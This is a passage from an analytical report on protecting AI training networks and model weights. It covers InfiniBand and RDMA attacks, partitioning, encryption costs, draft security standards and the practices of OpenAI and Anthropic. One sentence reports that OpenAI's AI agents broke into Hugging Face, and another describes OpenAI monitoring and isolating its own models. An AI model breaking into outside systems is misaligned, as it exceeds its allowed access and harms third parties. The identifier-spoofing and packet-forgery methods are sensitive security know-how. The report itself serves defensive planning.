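The same study found easier ways to disrupt a job. An ordinary user could forge messages that disconnected any RDMA connection in the network, and an administrator of one machine could forge congestion notices that slowed other machines' network cards. Either attack could stall a collective. With partitions, only machines in the same partition as the victim should be able to carry out these attacks.

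### Can a tenant fake its identity?

An InfiniBand boundary depends on the network identifying each card correctly. NVIDIA states that every card has a fixed hardware identifier that makes impersonation "nearly impossible", and that even an administrator on a compromised server can't override the keys. Oracle found that a customer with full control of a server can change the identifier. Since partitions list their members by identifier, a customer could try to join someone else's partition by copying a member's identifier. Oracle's account is more convincing on this point because its engineers run the network with such customers on it.

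At best, according to Oracle, the management software would notice the duplicate and shut down both cards. That would protect the data, but the victim's training job would stop until someone restored or replaced the card.

Oracle's remedy is a complete map of the network. In the factory, its manufacturing teams record the identifier of every card and switch, and the management software later compares the network with this record. If an identifier turns up at the wrong port, the software disables only that port. Oracle also gives every device its own management key, changes the keys daily and stops customers' servers from sending commands that could reconfigure the network.

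These measures act on identities and management messages, so they should have little effect on collectives. This supports the claim that a job boundary can add little overhead, but a strong boundary takes much more than assigning a partition key. Oracle says that InfiniBand was not designed for hostile tenants and that little practical guidance existed when its engineers started.

### Taps and compromised switches

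InfiniBand partition keys don't encrypt anything, so someone who taps a cable or compromises a switch can read the gradients and activations passing through it. NVIDIA nevertheless describes tenants on a shared InfiniBand network as "cryptographically and logically separated".

Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, who designed sRDMA, point out that an eavesdropper can also read the access tokens RDMA puts in each message and use them for further attacks. An attacker who can modify packets might even change code in another machine's memory.

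A single boundary is reasonable for a cable inside a rack whose operator the developer trusts, since locked buildings and guarded racks should make taps unlikely. Switches are a bigger worry because an attacker can compromise one remotely. Gao and colleagues argue for encryption inside data centres partly because network equipment is often misconfigured or missing security updates, and malicious insiders may intercept traffic.

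Network cards can encrypt this traffic between servers with little loss of bandwidth, so speed is a weaker reason to leave it unencrypted there than inside a server. Neither this encryption nor a job boundary helps developers who distrust the operator, because the operator controls both.

### When the job fills the cluster for months

A boundary around one job separates it from other jobs. If a single training run fills the cluster, there are no other jobs to keep out, and the remaining threats are mostly ones the boundary doesn't address.

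A permission check made only at the start of a run also misses any server compromised later, and that risk grows with the length of the run. Guo and Tomlinson note that large-scale training can take weeks or months. If, for illustration, each of 128 servers had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being compromised on any day, the chance of at least one compromise in a 90-day run would be 11%.

Operators can repeat some checks without inspecting each packet. For example, the servers could periodically produce new signed reports of their software, perhaps while the job saves its progress. These reports would reveal changed firmware but might miss malicious code running inside an approved program.

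The extra setup time for finer segmentation also matters less in a long run. If 192 partitions took an extra hour to configure, that would delay a 90-day run by less than 0.05%, but the same hour would be much harder to justify for a short experiment. Hardware failures add configuration work during the run, because every replacement server needs the right memberships before it can join, though a job-wide partition needs such an update too.

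### Reused identifiers

When a job ends, the network gives its virtual network identifier (VNI) to another job. If part of the old job is still running, the two could briefly share a network. To prevent this, the software in *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* forces any leftover containers to stop within 30 seconds of the job's end and waits more than 30 seconds before reissuing the VNI.

NVIDIA's partitioning software deals with the same risk by tracking hosts. When a tenant releases a server, nobody else can use it until the software confirms that it has been removed from its old partitions. By default, the software compares actual partition memberships with the intended ones every 60 seconds, so a mistaken change made elsewhere could last about a minute before the software corrects it.

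Both methods delay the reuse of a server or number but don't affect running jobs. Reused identifiers are therefore not a reason to reject the job boundary, though it must be implemented carefully to handle them.

### Workflows that outgrow the job

Training often needs other systems. In reinforcement learning, for instance, inference servers generate answers with the current model, the training job learns from them, and the new weights go back to the inference servers. Training also reads data from storage and saves copies of the model there.

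A boundary around the training job alone would block these exchanges, so operators widen it. With NVIDIA's partitioning software, two workloads can communicate only if the tenant puts them in the same InfiniBand partition. The Slingshot system lets several jobs share a VNI for similar reasons. Every system inside the wider boundary, including inference servers that handle requests from outside, can then reach the accelerators.

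Storage is a particularly attractive target because it may hold the whole model, no matter how finely the training job splits the model. Taranov and colleagues used forged RDMA packets to read and change data on remote disks. InfiniBand's limited membership suits shared storage, but NVIDIA's tool doesn't let tenants choose it when they create a partition. An operator can instead put storage on a separate network and allow only the connections the workflow needs.

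### What two draft standards ask for

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts from access to the weights instead of the job. It is a preliminary draft by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and data-centre operators. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, whose operations are comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

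The draft puts every system that needs direct access to a protected model's weights into a "Weight Enclave". Training, inference and fine-tuning can share one, which avoids moving large amounts of data across its edge. The enclave is therefore often wider than a boundary around one job, but its limits are much stricter. Only approved, signed code may run inside, each enclave must stay in a single facility, and hardware must cap the rate at which data leaves. Experiments that AI models write and run take place outside the enclave.

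The cap partly addresses the worry about compromised members. At 50 gigabytes per second, an 810-gigabyte model could cross the internal network in 16 seconds. If the enclave could send out only 0.1 megabytes per second, exporting the model would take 94 days. Thiergart and colleagues leave the limit to each organisation, so this rate is only an example. A cap would not stop sabotage, and a 12.7-gigabyte fragment could still leave in about a day and a half.

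The two drafts differ most in how specific they are about traffic inside the boundary:

| Subject | SL5 draft, version 0.1 | NIST draft, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption between accelerators | They must "cryptographically protect all data transmitted over chip-to-chip interconnects" | No specific rule for these links; presents confidential computing as a way to protect data in use |
| Identity | Accelerators "authenticate each other before exchanging data, without host-mediated trust" | "strict and continuous authentication and authorization for every user, device, application, and workflow" |
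| Which members may communicate | No list of permitted peers inside an enclave | No list of permitted peers inside a job |
| Monitoring | Watch the volume and pattern of traffic leaving the enclave | Watch "lateral inter-process communication patterns" |
| Outbound limit | Required, in hardware | Possible for some high-security data centres |

Neither draft is binding. Thiergart and colleagues plan further revisions, and the public comment period for the NIST draft ended on 25 September 2026.

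SL5's encryption rule names NVLink as an example. A separate rule requires accelerators to encrypt data before the host can access it, which would also cover data on its way to an ordinary network card. Hopper servers in NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode don't meet the first rule, because they leave NVLink unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts NVLink but still falls short of SL5, because its memory isolation depends on the processor's protected environment, while the draft calls for the accelerator to control it.

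NIST's requirement for continuous authentication is harder to apply to RDMA. The draft doesn't specify whether every packet must be authenticated or only each connection when it opens. If every packet must be, a partition key is weak evidence of identity, because all members of the partition share it. AES-GCM tags would be stronger evidence, since only a holder of the key can produce them. If checking each connection when it opens is enough, many existing systems already meet part of the requirement.

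Monitoring traffic between members is difficult too. Xing and colleagues point out that RDMA systems can't produce audit trails for investigators, since the processor takes no part in most transfers. Operators would have to collect the records from network cards or switches.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* suggests that, in the interim, operators start from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and document where accelerator networks need a substitute. For a training job, they could record that per-packet inspection is impractical on a certain link and that they use encryption, a stricter peer list or a cap on outbound traffic instead.

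### Which control stops which adversary

The right boundary depends on whom the developer wants to stop. The table assumes that hardware enforces the job boundary on every packet. "Finer segmentation" means rules that let each member reach only the peers it needs.

| Adversary | Job boundary | Finer segmentation | Encryption between members | Cap on outbound data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Blocks access | Adds little | Hides data if the boundary fails | Slows theft if the boundary fails |
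| Unprivileged program on a member's server | No protection | Limits the members it can target | Little protection if it can use the same encrypted channel | Slows theft |
| Compromised server in the job | No protection | Limits direct contact, to 17 of 127 servers in the example | No protection, because the server has the keys | Slows theft but not sabotage |
| Compromised switch | No protection, and the switch may enforce the boundary | No protection | Hides data and reveals changes, if applied end to end | Slows theft through the capped exit |
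| Cable tap | No protection | No protection | Hides data | No protection, because the tap bypasses the exit |
| Facility's operator | No protection | No protection | Works only if the operator can't obtain the keys, as in CC mode | No protection if the operator controls the cap |

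## How do developers and operators trade throughput against containment?

Operators can keep out other tenants and hide data from cable taps and compromised switches with hardware that should barely slow a training run. Protection against the facility's operator slows training far more because it requires confidential computing (CC) mode, which made training steps 11 to 48% longer in tests on eight-GPU servers.

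### The price of a slower step

Suppose a developer plans to train on 100,000 accelerators for 90 days, which comes to 216 million accelerator-hours. If CC mode makes each step 11% longer, as it did for Asad and Grunseid's mixture-of-experts model, the developer can add about 11,000 accelerators to keep the schedule, or finish after about 100 days. Both choices use about 24 million more accelerator-hours:

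extra cost = accelerators × planned hours × increase in step time × price per accelerator-hour

IntuitionLabs collected rental rates from providers' pricing pages in September 2026. On-demand prices at Amazon, Google and Microsoft ranged from about $6.88 to $14.24 per GPU-hour. The last column applies both the low and the high price.

| Increase in step time | Basis | Extra accelerators | Or extra days | Extra cost |
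|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A separate VNI for the job, at worst | 1,000 | 0.9 | $15–31 million |
| 11% | CC mode, MoE model on eight B200s | 11,000 | 9.9 | $163–338 million |
| 13% | CC mode, dense model on eight B200s | 13,000 | 11.7 | $193–400 million |
| 24% | The same dense model, plus the estimated detour through host memory on 128 servers | 24,000 | 21.6 | $357–738 million |
| 27% | CC mode, full fine-tuning on eight B300s | 27,000 | 24.3 | $401–830 million |

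These figures are rough because nobody has published a test of CC mode on close to 100,000 accelerators, and because the calculation assumes that training speed rises in proportion to the number of accelerators. The 1% row is an upper bound, because the test behind it measured only network speed, which affects only part of a training step.

On-demand list prices also overstate what a large customer pays. If a long contract cut the price to $3 per GPU-hour, the 11% slowdown would cost about $71 million. A developer could instead buy the GPUs. IntuitionLabs found prices of $3 million to $6.5 million for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, so 11,000 more would cost about $460 million to $990 million. If the racks lasted five years, a 90-day run would account for about 5% of that purchase cost, or $23 million to $49 million, excluding electricity, buildings and staff.

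Prices have also moved a lot. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that GPU rents and AI token prices moved in opposite directions during the year, although investors read both as signs of demand. A developer would do better to use its own contract price or a current index. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly B200 index that combines prices from across the rental market.

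### Four levels of protection

The options below run from least to most protective, and each normally includes the ones above it.

| Arrangement | Whom it adds protection against | Effect on training | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated cluster with a guarded perimeter | Outsiders | None on collectives inside the perimeter | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose parts of such a perimeter |
| Isolation per job | Other jobs on the same network | No more than 1% of network speed in a two-node test | Oracle, for each customer's cluster; tests on Isambard-AI |
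| Encryption between servers | Cable taps and, if end to end, compromised switches | Under 1% of bandwidth with large packets; no published test of collectives between GPUs | Google and Meta, for ordinary data-centre traffic |
| Full CC mode | The facility's operator | Steps 11 to 48% longer within one server, and probably more across servers | Tinfoil, for inference |

The first three arrangements together should slow training by a few per cent at most. The fourth slows it several times as much, so a developer that stops at the third gives up protection against one adversary to keep most of the throughput.

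Evidence about who uses each arrangement gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. Oracle's engineers describe partitions they run in production. Gao and colleagues report TLS encryption at Google and Meta, but this doesn't show whether either company encrypts the collectives of a training run.

The known uses of CC mode are mostly in inference. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, lists confidential computing services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but this doesn't show that anyone trains large models on them. The guide covers only inference and leaves out the links between accelerators, which cause much of the slowdown in training.

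Operators and developers have different choices. A cloud operator decides whether to partition its network or encrypt the traffic on its network cards. A developer renting from it can ask for CC mode, but only if the operator has bought hardware that supports it and installed the right firmware.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI tightened security on its research clusters after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company isolated higher-risk and untrusted workloads from the internet and designed the controls so that an intruder who compromises one workload or supporting service cannot get out through it alone. It also requires stronger sandboxes for untrusted code and has removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

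OpenAI reports that this work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no breakdown, so the network's share of the cost is unclear. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. That is longer than the ten days an 11% slowdown would add to a 90-day run, although the slowdown would recur with every run.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. OpenAI has therefore accepted an overhead in the same range as CC mode's to address a threat it considered serious enough, the behaviour of its own models. Encrypted links would do little to contain that threat, because a model running inside the job works on the decrypted data.

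Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on its "ASL-3" security measures in May 2025. It describes limits on outbound data, a rule that a second person must approve any employee's access to model weights, and a list of approved software for staff computers. The report includes segmentation and encryption among the network measures but doesn't specify whether either applies to the links between accelerators.

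Anthropic has since tested much stricter isolation. In May 2026, its Frontier Safety Roadmap expressed scepticism that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test how much isolation reduces productivity, and it planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments "in the near future". It has not published the productivity results. Lost productivity could matter more than slower collectives, since cutting a network off from the internet makes every researcher's work harder, even if step time doesn't change.

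| Developer | Disclosed practice | Stated intention | Left unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Isolates risky workloads from the internet; sandboxes untrusted code; monitors models | Finish moving paused workloads to the stricter environments | The August 2026 post does not mention encrypting traffic between accelerators |
| Anthropic | Limits outbound data; requires two people for access to weights; uses segmentation and encryption in some form | Run inference in isolated environments; improve physical security at its data centres | The May 2025 report does not specify which links it encrypts |

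Neither gap shows that a company leaves its training network unencrypted. Anthropic redacts its public roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, and OpenAI has the same reason to redact.

Plans are weak evidence of practice as well. According to The Decoder, OpenAI once proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach a GPU and letting only authorised GPUs decrypt them. The proposal doesn't show that OpenAI has built the system, which would protect stored weights but not necessarily encrypt the gradients that GPUs exchange. Plans can also change. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company's candidate projects in February 2026 included a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout model development. In April, it chose two others: the isolated environment and a method for checking which model produced an output.

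### Capping the data that leaves

Anthropic's limits on outbound data contain the weights without affecting collective communication, because accelerators exchange gradients and activations inside the secure environment and the limits apply only to data leaving it. Anthropic explains in its announcement of the ASL-3 measures that the limits take advantage of the size of a model's weights. A thief has to move so much data that the transfer either takes a long time or stands out enough for security systems to block it.

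The company hasn't published its cap. As an example, take one terabyte of weights, enough for 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, and a cap of 100 megabits per second:

time = 8 × 10^12 bits / 10^8 bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

A server with eight 400-gigabit network cards can send 32,000 times as much data per second to other servers in the job as the cap allows across the boundary. The cap can therefore be very strict without slowing training, as long as the whole job runs inside the boundary.

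A thief could shrink the weights first. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality.

| Cap on outbound data | Time for 1 TB | Time after shrinking to 250 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

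At the higher caps, security staff would have to notice the theft and respond within hours. A thief could make the transfer look like normal traffic by using only 5% of a 100-megabit cap, and would still have the full terabyte in less than 19 days. The cap also has to apply to all the exits combined, because otherwise a thief with access to ten exits could send ten times as much.

The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, or from stealing a copy of the weights from a backup or a partner's servers. It also does little to protect research secrets, because they are tiny compared with weights. Ten megabytes of training code would pass through a 100-megabit-per-second exit in less than a second. RAND, an American research institute, counts algorithmic insights among the most strategically valuable assets in AI. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that, from 2012 to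 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

Bandwidth caps seriously obstruct training when one job spans several sites. If two data centres each hold a copy of a 405-billion-parameter model and combine their gradients once per step, each site has to send about 810 gigabytes at each step, which would take 18 hours at 100 megabits per second. The developer would have to enclose both sites in one boundary and encrypt the link between them, or train at a single site. The SL5 Task Force says its own draft rules could rule out training across sites if nobody can secure a fast connection between them, because large transfers would then have to travel on physical media.

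### RAND's security levels

Arguments about how much protection a developer needs often use the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The lowest level, SL1, covers protection against amateurs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the top two, SL4 and SL5, as protection against threats ranging from leading state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models that need SL4 or SL5. The protected environment should resist physical attacks, generate and store the key to the weights internally, and run only audited and signed code. The two companies add that the owner of a dangerous model may want to keep the weights in such an environment from the start of training, so that even the owner's staff can't read them directly. The training run would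 then incur the full overhead of CC mode.

Anthropic's ASL-3 measures have a more modest aim. They are meant to stop criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and insiders who have no access to systems that hold weights, but not states that target the company specifically or insiders who do have such access. A developer with that aim has little reason to run training in CC mode, which mainly guards against an operator who controls the hardware.

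In its account of the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) writes that it implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost but might be unable to reach higher levels alone. It quotes RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. That judgement covers much more than network encryption, including staff vetting and physical security, so faster encrypted links alone would not make SL5 achievable.

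### The case for speed

A developer that fears falling behind a rival has good reason to keep its training fast. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic argues that some safety commitments make sense only if other companies match them. A careful developer that keeps them alone might fall behind, which could lead to worse results for safety.

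If every training run took 11% longer, a developer would need a full year to do what an otherwise equal rival finished in 329 days, leaving it about five weeks behind. That might decide which company releases a new model first. But the estimate assumes that training speed alone sets the pace, and OpenAI's two-week pause shows how much time other problems can take.

Slower steps also leave expensive hardware idle. With 100,000 accelerators, steps that take 11% longer waste the equivalent of about 9,900 chips. Developers may be unable to replace that capacity during a shortage. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to buying drugs. Companies have put considerable effort into avoiding such waste. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) presents a network protocol that OpenAI developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel,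 Microsoft and NVIDIA to make training networks faster and more resilient.

The shortage seems to have eased by the end of the year. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* draws on conversations with brokers. Parekh (2026) describes Anthropic returning rented chips to SpaceX and SpaceX cutting its rents, in a newsletter post from 30 November titled *AI*. Cheaper chips only partly weaken this argument for speed, because spare servers in another company's building don't help a training run that needs all its accelerators on one fast network.

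A developer can most easily justify favoring speed over containment in a building it owns and guards. Because the developer also operates the facility, CC mode protects mainly against its own staff and intruders who take over the host software. Isolating jobs, encrypting traffic on the network cards and capping outbound data would remove many of the other risks with much less overhead than CC mode. The developer could spend some of the savings from leaving CC mode off on better staff screening and tighter physical security.

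### The case for protection

A thief who copies the weights gets the result of the whole training run. At the list prices above, a 90-day run on 100,000 accelerators costs about $1.5 billion to $3.1 billion to rent. Stronger protection is worth buying if:

reduction in the chance of theft × loss from theft > cost of the protection

If CC mode adds 11% to the cost of a run, and a theft would cost the developer as much as the run did, CC mode would have to lower the chance of theft by more than 11 percentage points to be worth using. That would be hard to achieve if the developer already has good perimeter controls. If the loss were ten times the cost of the run, for example because the model could help someone build weapons, the threshold would fall to 1.1 points. Disagreements over CC mode therefore depend heavily on how dangerous people expect the next models to be and how likely they think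 a state is to try to steal them.

A developer bears only part of that loss, because if a stolen model helps an attacker, most of the victims will be other people. But the developer bears all of the losses from slower training. Companies that consider only their own losses will therefore tend to protect their models too little. A rule that applied to all of them would also remove the fear of falling behind competitors.

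The case for CC mode is stronger in rented facilities, because the landlord controls the hardware. In Parekh's example, the landlord also develops AI and competes with its tenant. Contracts can require good security, and Anthropic says in its ASL-3 report that it expects partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including protection against insiders. But contracts depend on the partner following them, while CC mode limits what the operator's staff can read even if they break the rules. Neither Parekh nor Anthropic describes how the company protected its work on SpaceX's chips.

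Hardware takes years to plan and buy, so developers have reason to decide early whether to encrypt. Software encryption was very slow in most of Lee and colleagues' tests, so a developer whose chips lack encryption circuits can't make up for the lack with a later software update. Fast encrypted training across servers also needs compatible processors, network cards and drivers, not just the right GPUs.

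The SL5 Task Force has built its programme around this problem. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*), one of its leaders, said its mission was to make SL5 an option for American AI companies within three years. The task force now aims for 2028 or 2029, and writes that it wants to reach this level while respecting competitive pressure and the need for fast innovation. Engineers from AI companies take part, which should keep the requirements practical but also gives the companies a say in rules that could slow them down.

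In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who worked on RAND's original security levels, argues for a national programme with a similar purpose. It would protect AI systems from nearly all attackers and give the United States the option of reaching SL5 if that became strategically important.

A developer can delay the slowdown from encryption by buying hardware that supports encrypted training, testing it on small jobs and leaving CC mode off until its models become dangerous enough to justify slower training. It would still pay for the more capable hardware and the testing up front. The difficult part is turning CC mode on in time, because encryption can't recover weights that have already been stolen.
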